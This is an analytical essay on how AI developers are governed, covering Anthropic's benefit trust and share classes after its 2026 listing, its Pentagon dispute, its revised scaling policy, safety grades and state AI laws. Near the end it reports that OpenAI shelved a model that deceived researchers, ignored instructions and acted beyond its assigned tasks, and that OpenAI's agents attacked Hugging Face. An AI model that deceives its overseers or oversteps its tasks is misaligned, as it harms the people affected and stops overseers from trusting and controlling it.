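When Anthropic explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it conceded much of what critics say about public benefit corporations. It wrote that this legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit, but that it neither makes them "directly accountable to other stakeholders" nor gives them a personal incentive to serve the public.

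Anthropic created the trust to hold its directors accountable for the public benefit. The trust has a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It could remove any of those four for neglecting the public benefit, as shareholders of an ordinary company might remove a director for neglecting profit. The trustees themselves would lose no money if Anthropic delayed a profitable model.

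Anthropic wanted its trustees to act in extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit usually went together. The trustees could, for example, make sure that executives had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

### What the trustees can do

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can ask the company for any information or resources their purpose reasonably requires. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the cost would clearly exceed the benefit. Ordinary shareholders have far less access, but trustees still have to know what to ask for.

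The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter by a contributor to the online forum LessWrong.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Anthropic's stock market filing. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, but Anthropic's trustees can only advise the directors or replace them. Suppose the board decides on Monday to release a dangerous model on Friday, and the trustees hear about it on Wednesday. They have two days to persuade the directors or find up to four replacements. The power to dismiss directors is therefore much more useful against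 a board that is careless for a year than against one bad decision, although directors who want to keep their seats may listen to the trustees' advice.

### Who judges the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues say makes their peers re-evaluate them often. This is a check on one bad trustee, because the others can decline to re-elect her, but it does little if all five are complacent in the same way.

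The trust agreement lets only the company itself and groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough enforce the trust. All of them run Anthropic or have money in it. Shareholders would have a strong incentive to sue if the trustees slowed the company down without good reason, but the people entitled to sue would profit if the trustees let it move too fast. The public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect, cannot sue in either case.

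Outsiders have also had trouble finding out who the trustees are. Two of the original five, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had particular expertise in AI safety. Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, left because of a possible conflict of interest. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the trust, complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Matheny's departure became known only months later.

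By October 2026 the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees at that time were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

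A lack of AI safety expertise among the trustees matters less than it would if they approved models themselves. A former central banker may be very good at choosing sensible directors. But trustees also have to judge whether those directors are keeping the company safe, and a group with no AI safety specialist will find it harder to tell a good safety report from one that is merely reassuring.

### Failsafe or kill switch

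Shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, under "failsafe" provisions described in Anthropic's 2023 announcement. The required majority grows over time because Anthropic expected that it would later have less need to experiment and more at stake.

Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of an earlier charter, put the later threshold at 85 percent of the voting power, with an alternative route that required 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock. But loops found no such override in the charter as amended in September 2026. That charter required the trust's consent to convert its share into an ordinary one. Loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. A separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular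 way, was not public either.

Morley and colleagues defend the override as protection for shareholders in an untried experiment. Without it, investors would have no remedy if the trustees turned out foolish or fanatical. Fried and Reiter blame overseers who cannot be removed for the trouble at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and they think the override makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. But according to Fortune's (2026) summary of their paper, Anthropic has not solved the underlying tension between investors and mission.

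Stein-Perlman was more pessimistic about the same provision, concluding that if shareholders can abolish the trust whenever it harms their interests enough, the trustees have power only over matters that shareholders don't much care about. In 2024, when Anthropic had not published the thresholds, he thought outsiders had little reason to be reassured.

The wording of the override, at least as Anthropic and its lawyers have described it, favours Stein-Perlman's reading. Shareholders with enough votes can use it without showing that the trustees have acted unreasonably. A company that wanted only to protect itself against bad trustees could have let a judge or an independent panel remove them for misconduct.

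How much that matters depends on how hard it is to get 85 percent of the votes. That would be close to impossible in most shareholder disputes, but perhaps not in a crisis. About nine in ten of OpenAI's employees united behind Sam Altman within days, and shareholders who feared losing a fortune might act just as quickly.

Anthropic's general counsel said in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares and so would not count towards a supermajority. This keeps two powerful companies out of the decision, but it also means fewer shareholders have to agree. If non-voting investors owned 30 percent of a company, for example, 85 percent of the votes would represent only 59.5 percent of its stock.

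### What the public bought

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, on terms that changed who could use an override like this. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the first trades, at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. By the close on 20 November, the price had fallen to $88.91.

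There are five classes of stock, and buyers could get only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
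| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

Anthropic warned that ordinary investors, who hold Class A shares, generally could not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

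The founders' voting majority does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of those shares. They would then own about 2 percent of the company and still have 50.1 percent of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away as much as 98 percent and keep a say over the special share. If all seven did so, they would control most of the votes with about 0.2 percent of the stock, whereas Mark Zuckerberg has to own a good deal of Meta to control it.

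This has advantages for the mission. A founder who has given most of her shares to charity has less reason to chase a higher share price, and Anthropic can sell new stock without letting investors outvote her. But defenders of founder control usually argue that founders lose money when they make mistakes, and that argument weakens as founders give away their shares. Founders may also keep voting power over shares that charities own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

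Who belongs to the founders' group is itself a private matter. Dina (2026) noticed in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing left out one co-founder. Anthropic replied that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

If fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group for 90 days, their special share disappears and Class A holders decide the matters the founders used to decide. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them have left.

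### Who would win

Four decisions show how these powers fit together.

| Decision | Who normally prevails | Who could stop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electing the trust's four directors | The trustees | Employees, for one of the four seats |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders | Class A holders, if the founders can't agree |
| Changing the trust against its will | A supermajority of shareholders | Almost certainly the founders |
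| Selling the company | The board and the founders together | Either of them |

The trust does not fully control one of its four board seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, that seat belongs to a "designated" director. When the trustees choose this director, or dismiss him without accusing him of misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees.

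The trustees can fill three seats as they like and the founders can fill three, so the designated director has the deciding vote whenever the two sides disagree. If the trustees want someone in that seat who would slow the company down, but the committee objects and the staff side with it, the trustees have to choose someone more acceptable or leave the seat empty. This is probably part of what Mowshowitz means when he says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

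The employees are an odd choice of referee because many of them own Anthropic stock, though they also know far more about its models than public shareholders do, and many joined because of its mission. OpenAI's staff also had a great deal of money at stake when they forced its board out in 2023. Anthropic's rules in effect give its employees a small part of the power that OpenAI's staff used then. This is better than a threat to resign over a weekend, since the employees' say covers only one seat and leaves the trustees in office. But people with a financial interest can still decide whether trustees without one keep their majority.

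The founders have enough votes to decide any election for the other three directors. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. Suppose three founders want to re-elect a director, three want to replace her and one abstains. If 60 percent of the Class A votes favour replacing her, 60 percent of the founders' votes are counted the same way and she loses. Public investors therefore have real power over these seats only when the founders can't reach a majority.

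Whether the trust could be changed is harder to predict, because it depends on which votes count. If the threshold is still 85 percent of all voting power and includes the founders' special share, outside investors can't reach it without the founders, since everybody else has only 49.9 percent. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, which is about 70 percent of the remaining votes. If a quarter of Class A holders didn't vote, the founders would need 93 percent of those who did. If the special share doesn't count, the founders could come close to blocking a change with their ordinary stock, and would need few allies to block it.

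Either way, the listing has made the override much less useful to investors who are angry with the trust. Fried and Reiter liked the override because it gave investors a last resort against bad overseers. Since the listing, investors probably need the support of the seven founders to use it, and the founders are also the managers the trust is supposed to keep in check. Stein-Perlman's worry about shareholders now applies mainly to the founders.

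A sale of the company needs the approval of the board and then, under ordinary Delaware law, of a majority of the votes. If a rival offered 50 percent more than the market price, the trust's directors could refuse because they thought the buyer reckless, as a PBC's directors are allowed to do. If they accepted, the founders could still vote the deal down. Public shareholders could not force a sale that both groups opposed or prevent one that both wanted. They would get the higher price only if both groups approved the sale, whereas Twitter's board thought it owed its shareholders the best price.

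### Investors with no votes

Anthropic has dealt with half of the problem Tallarita saw in AI developers' need for cash. Its investors can't vote the directors out, but some can still decide how much money it gets and on what terms.

Google is one of them. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner adds that Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the time of the listing. This reduced the further financing that Anthropic could request, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. A safety delay that made Anthropic miss a target could put some of that money at risk, even if Google took no part in a shareholders' meeting.

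Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, also bought about $1 billion of its stock. It has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9 percent interest to help pay for renting chips. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount, it would owe about $3.8 billion in interest for the first year. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power total roughly $800 billion. A company with such large bills can't stay cautious for long if caution drives customers away, no matter who elects its board.

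Anthropic is less exposed to any single investor than OpenAI was to Microsoft in 2023. Zinner estimates that Anthropic raised about $117 billion after costs from the listing and a private sale of shares. With that much money, it could survive a quarrel with one supplier, so Weiss's argument about investors' threats is weaker in Anthropic's case.

Investors do not seem to have minded having so little control. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that PBC status might make some of them pay less for the stock. If it did, the effect was too small to prevent Anthropic's initial public offering from being the largest in history. Buyers may have trusted the founders and trustees to make money, and may also have concluded, like the sceptics, that the mission would rarely cost them much.

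### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic made its clearest public choice between principle and revenue before the listing. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic would not back down in February 2026, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military work.

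Anthropic's immediate loss was small relative to its revenue. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The more serious danger was that other government contractors would stop using Claude. Some may have, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent that quarter. Mowshowitz considered this growth disappointing and mainly blamed rivals' better models.

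In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic sought a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

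The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is awkward for any developer with a mission, because a company that wants to prevent harmful uses of its product has to keep some control over it after the sale, and a customer may regard that control as a threat.

Neither court asked whether Anthropic's directors had balanced profit and public benefit properly, and the mission would not have settled that question. A director could argue that humanity benefits when AI companies refuse to build tools for mass surveillance. She could also argue that humanity benefits when democracies have the best technology, and that a less careful supplier would take Anthropic's place if it refused. Both arguments fit the words "long-term benefit of humanity". Everyone could see whether Anthropic gave way, because it had named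 two specific uses it would not allow.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some loss of money, and a great deal of government hostility, for a principle. It is much weaker evidence that the trust makes a difference. Amodei announced the refusal in his own name, when the directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority of the board. The trustees may well have supported him, but a determined founder at an ordinary private company could also have refused if he controlled enough votes.

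### The trust's record

The trust's known decisions are mostly appointments, and it was slow to make them. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Longterm Wiki, the trust's powers reached their full extent in November 2024, but its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has reviewed the trust's influence, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects a majority.

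The trust's majority on the board lasted about a month. In May Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and his seat was still empty in late October. Under the charter that loops read that month, the chief executive normally breaks ties. So for at least five months, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had voted against each other.

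There is no evidence that the board split this way, and the trustees may have been looking for the right person. But they could have restored their majority at any time by naming someone. People who thought their main job was to restrain management in an emergency would surely have treated the vacancy as urgent.

The trust's remaining appointees were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Stein-Perlman was already complaining in 2024 that the trust was choosing directors from outside AI safety, but he perhaps undervalues their business experience. OpenAI's board in 2023 included a researcher who specialised in AI policy, and it still failed to explain to staff and investors why it had dismissed the chief executive. People who have run large companies are more likely to know how to win such a fight, though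 it's unclear whether they would start one over a danger that hasn't yet hurt anybody.

Anthropic has also restricted access to some of its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Limiting Mythos presumably costs Anthropic some sales, though fewer than withholding the whole model would.

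It is unclear whether the trustees had any part in that decision. They influence the company mainly through private advice and their choice of directors, so outsiders couldn't tell a release that the trustees had delayed from one that executives had delayed on their own. On the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when the mission and commercial interests conflict. Formally, the trust's directors can, if all four seats are full and all four directors agree. But the public can't know whether they have ever done so, because Anthropic doesn't have to publish what its trustees advise or how its directors vote.

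## Whether mission-led developers behave differently, and what outside rules add

Outsiders can compare how AI companies behave, even though they can't watch Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee at work. If mission overseers make developers more careful, OpenAI and Anthropic should be more careful than Google, Meta and xAI, which have no such overseers.

### The safety grades

The fullest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. Its staff collected company documents, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in the domains they knew best. The institute then averaged the grades,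 counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |

The two companies with mission overseers came first and second, though neither did well. (The index also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its score is just below the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth.) The last column covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and the experts thought no company had a good one.

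One of the index's governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic could earn credit for having a trust even if the trust had done nothing. Dropping the whole governance domain doesn't change the companies' ranking, though it almost eliminates OpenAI's lead over Google, an ordinary corporation. The published letter grades in the other five domains average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

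Other indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its statement against building superintelligence. The experts could weight the indicators in each domain as they liked. The institute also could not verify what companies said about themselves. A company that publishes more therefore has an advantage over one that is equally careful but says less. The evidence stops before July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

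### Five companies with too many differences

Even perfect grades could not isolate the effect of legal form. If form made no difference, two companies picked at random from these five would take the top two places one time in ten. Companies with the same form also differ a lot. Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points more than xAI, while OpenAI scored only 0.27 more than Google DeepMind.

A bigger problem than chance is that something other than company structure could explain the grades. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to be more careful, and then designed a company with a trust. Their caution could explain both the trust and the good grades. The companies' products also differ. Meta's grade for current harms reflects its record on children's safety, which has more to do with running social networks than with who elects its board.

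Grades have also changed when legal form has not. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from a D to a D+ after new leaders took over its AI work, and xAI fell from a D to an F. xAI stopped being a benefit corporation in 2024, before the institute published its first index, so there is no earlier grade to compare. The label was unreliable anyway, because xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court a year after giving up the status.

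The German reform of 1994 was good evidence about worker directors because a cut-off date divided many similar companies into two groups. Nothing comparable has happened to AI developers, so we can't tell from the grades whether mission overseers did some good or cautious founders did all of it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Promises to pause are a harder test than general good practice, because a developer that keeps one could lose its place in the market. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Only two of the four have mission overseers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

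Anthropic's promise was the best known. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that rule with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which when it must delay a highly capable model depends on its competitors. A model is highly capable if, for example, it could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model and it can't make a strong case that its own is safe. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors have contained the danger, but it has not yet matched them.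 Neither promise applies if some competitors are close behind and careless.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But the old policy would have required some future models to be protected against theft by the best-equipped governments, and the new policy makes this a recommendation to the whole industry instead.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this exception dated from the second version. They complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

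Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore object but had no veto, and the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board in February. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but changing the policy is not a breach. Semafor reported that one board member defended the change in writing, preferring flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". There appears to be no public record of the directors' votes or the trustees' advice.

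Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a less careful rival's models add 6, for a total of 8. If Anthropic pauses, its 2 points disappear, but the rival may take the lead and take less care. If the rival's share then rises to 9, the pause has increased the total risk. If it rises only to 7, the pause has reduced the risk and was right. Nobody can measure these numbers, and the company estimating them would lose a great deal of money by pausing.

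Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They also accept that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. One of the index's experts was much harsher, writing that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

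### What a written commitment adds

Everyone in this argument agrees on what Anthropic changed, because the old and new versions of its policy are both in writing. The policy provides a standard for judging the company's conduct that its mission does not, since a director could defend either pausing or staying ahead of careless rivals as good for humanity.

But Anthropic could rewrite the standard when it became inconvenient. In the earlier example of three projects, fixing the weight on profit restrained the manager only because he couldn't change it afterwards. Anthropic can change its rules, although it has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. That is better than inventing a justification after the event, but it is still a weak constraint. Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May.

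The new policy gives outsiders more information. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto over the excuse most likely to tempt a company in a race. However, the board can remove this approval requirement from the policy and only has to consult the trustees first.

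A precise commitment can also leave out what people care about most. After American forces reportedly used Claude in a strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 children, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role. According to the index, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The rule was clear enough to apply, but Anthropic lacked information about what had happened, and its compliance was little comfort to the people affected.

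### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made the opposite kind of decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

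OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. Its safety overview for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, described a "blocking" evaluation that a model has to pass before staff can use it. The evaluation tests alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6.1 failed that test or a later one, or what score would have been enough. Outsiders therefore know that the model fell short, but they would have had no way to tell if OpenAI had quietly lowered the standard.

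It is also unclear who made the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained it publicly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews such questions, but the index criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule the group. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could have stopped the release if managers had wanted to go ahead. There is no public sign that the committee had to intervene, or that OpenAI Group's board voted. The charter's clause on safety decisions would have made it very hard for investors to object in court.

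The decision is welcome evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished product. It is weaker evidence that the mission was the reason, because an ordinary company might well have done the same. Customers don't want software that lies to them and opens apps without permission, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell.

OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. California's attorney general, who was investigating the attack, served a subpoena the same week OpenAI shelved the model. The company may have become more careful because it had learned from the accident, because a prosecutor was watching, or both.

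The two decisions suggest that a published promise matters less than one might hope. Anthropic had not yet been forced to keep its best-known promise to pause when it abandoned that promise. OpenAI had also weakened its promise, but it paused some training and shelved a model after something had gone badly wrong.

### What three state laws add

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They apply to large developers regardless of legal form. xAI could end its duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public's by giving up its benefit corporation status, but its shareholders can't vote to exempt it from these laws.

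The laws turn a voluntary standard into a legal one. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and in California a developer that breaks its own framework is breaking the law. But the developer still writes the framework. SB 53 lets it weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped a change like the one Anthropic made in February. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically break the law.

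The laws do more to make developers disclose information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In California they must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports go to officials who don't own shares in the company and whom it didn't choose. However, the deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from its victim.

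Employees may know of a danger sooner, and the California and Illinois laws protect certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The laws also require developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal warnings and to update the employee every month on the investigation. This could help with the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they depended on a chief executive they no longer trusted. The index suggests that companies need such rules, since only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy. But having mission overseers did not guarantee a better policy. The index rated Google's unpublished policy 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4.

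Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies report. It is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it claimed to have run. It is harder to judge whether the company chose the right test, and an auditor checking the company against its own framework may never consider that question.

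The laws also let someone outside the company judge violations and punish them. In California only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in roughly $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fines would matter more if a court counted many violations, and an official finding that a developer had hidden an accident could drive away customers. But the fines alone would not deter a company that expected to make billions from an early release.

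Some people want strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if nobody could prove they were careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that the idea is gaining support but warns that it might not work. Strict liability could also discourage open models and push AI companies to enter their customers' businesses.

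Strict liability makes developers much more accountable than a mission does, because it gives injured people the right to sue. It works badly for the worst disasters, though, because a developer can't pay out more than it is worth, so the law would also have to make developers buy insurance.

### Whether promises have delayed regulation

Bebchuk and Tallarita expected promises to stakeholders to weaken the demand for laws. If they are right about AI, we would expect the companies with the broadest missions to have helped prevent regulation. The index records what each developer did about the three laws and about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

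| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | No position listed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Unclear | No position listed | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through trade groups | Trade group opposed |
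| xAI | Musk supported it | No public position | No public position | No public position |

OpenAI's record gives the theory some support. In 2023 it lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, and in 2025 it supported a federal law that would override state rules. The index's reviewers describe OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, but the evidence they received lists no public position. OpenAI did write to California's governor, warning that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

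OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight what it considers burdensome regulation, including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any super PAC. But critics understandably distrust the mission when a leader of a company devoted to humanity helps finance a campaign against outside control.

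Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed two of the three laws, opposed an attempt to override state rules in 2025, and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Williams and Freund still think it does too little, because a company that says it can't pause alone has good reason to push hard for rules that bind everyone. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argues that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win regulations that keep smaller competitors out. That worry is reasonable in general, but the California and New York laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, such as Anthropic.

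The two companies with mission overseers have behaved quite differently, and Google and Meta, which have no such mission, fought regulation. Opponents argued mainly about innovation, trade secrets and conflicting rules. Evidence that legislators voted against a bill because they trusted a company's promise to humanity would help confirm the theory, but the lobbying records don't show that.

The opponents' political position has also weakened. All three states passed their laws after OpenAI and Anthropic became famous for their missions. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

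Voluntary promises may have made the laws easier to write. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's policy and the eleven similar ones that followed became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This is strong evidence against the claim that promises simply delay regulation. But legislators who started from the companies' documents passed laws that let companies write their own standards, and they might have required more if they had started from the dangers of AI. The size of this effect is a guess, because nobody knows what they would have passed without those documents.

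### Repairs inside the company

Companies could also make themselves more accountable without waiting for legislators, most obviously by setting measurable targets. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and require the board's approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. The Future of Life Institute wants developers to replace vague thresholds with numerical ones. These ideas would help, but targets for spending are easier to set than targets for safety. A company that had to devote a tenth of its computing power to safety research could meet the target by relabeling ordinary product testing as safety research.

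Audits would make that kind of relabelling riskier. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of the results. A risk report must have a full outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this work yet. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by promising to use them.

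Auditors also have to be willing to criticise the company that pays them. Under its policy, Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and tries to avoid those who depend entirely on AI developers for their income. A regulator could do more by choosing the auditor itself and charging the company for the audit.

Letting more people sue is more powerful but riskier. Letting anyone challenge how OpenAI's directors balanced the three interests would invite contradictory complaints and more lawsuits from rivals such as Musk. It would be better to let a few independent nonprofits enforce only specific published promises, because a judge can easily tell, for example, whether a company published a report on time. But companies would probably promise less if others could enforce their promises, as Anthropic's retreat from a promise that nobody could enforce suggests. Losing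 some promises seems acceptable, since those that companies would withdraw at the first threat of a lawsuit are worth little to the public.

If affected groups had seats on the board, a union of illustrators or a town beside a data centre could choose a director, question managers and replace its director if she failed them. But she would represent the illustrators or the town, and no one could elect a director on behalf of people not yet born. The German evidence also suggests that a minority of seats does little to change who gets the money. Such directors would probably be more useful for finding problems than for deciding how much caution humanity needs.

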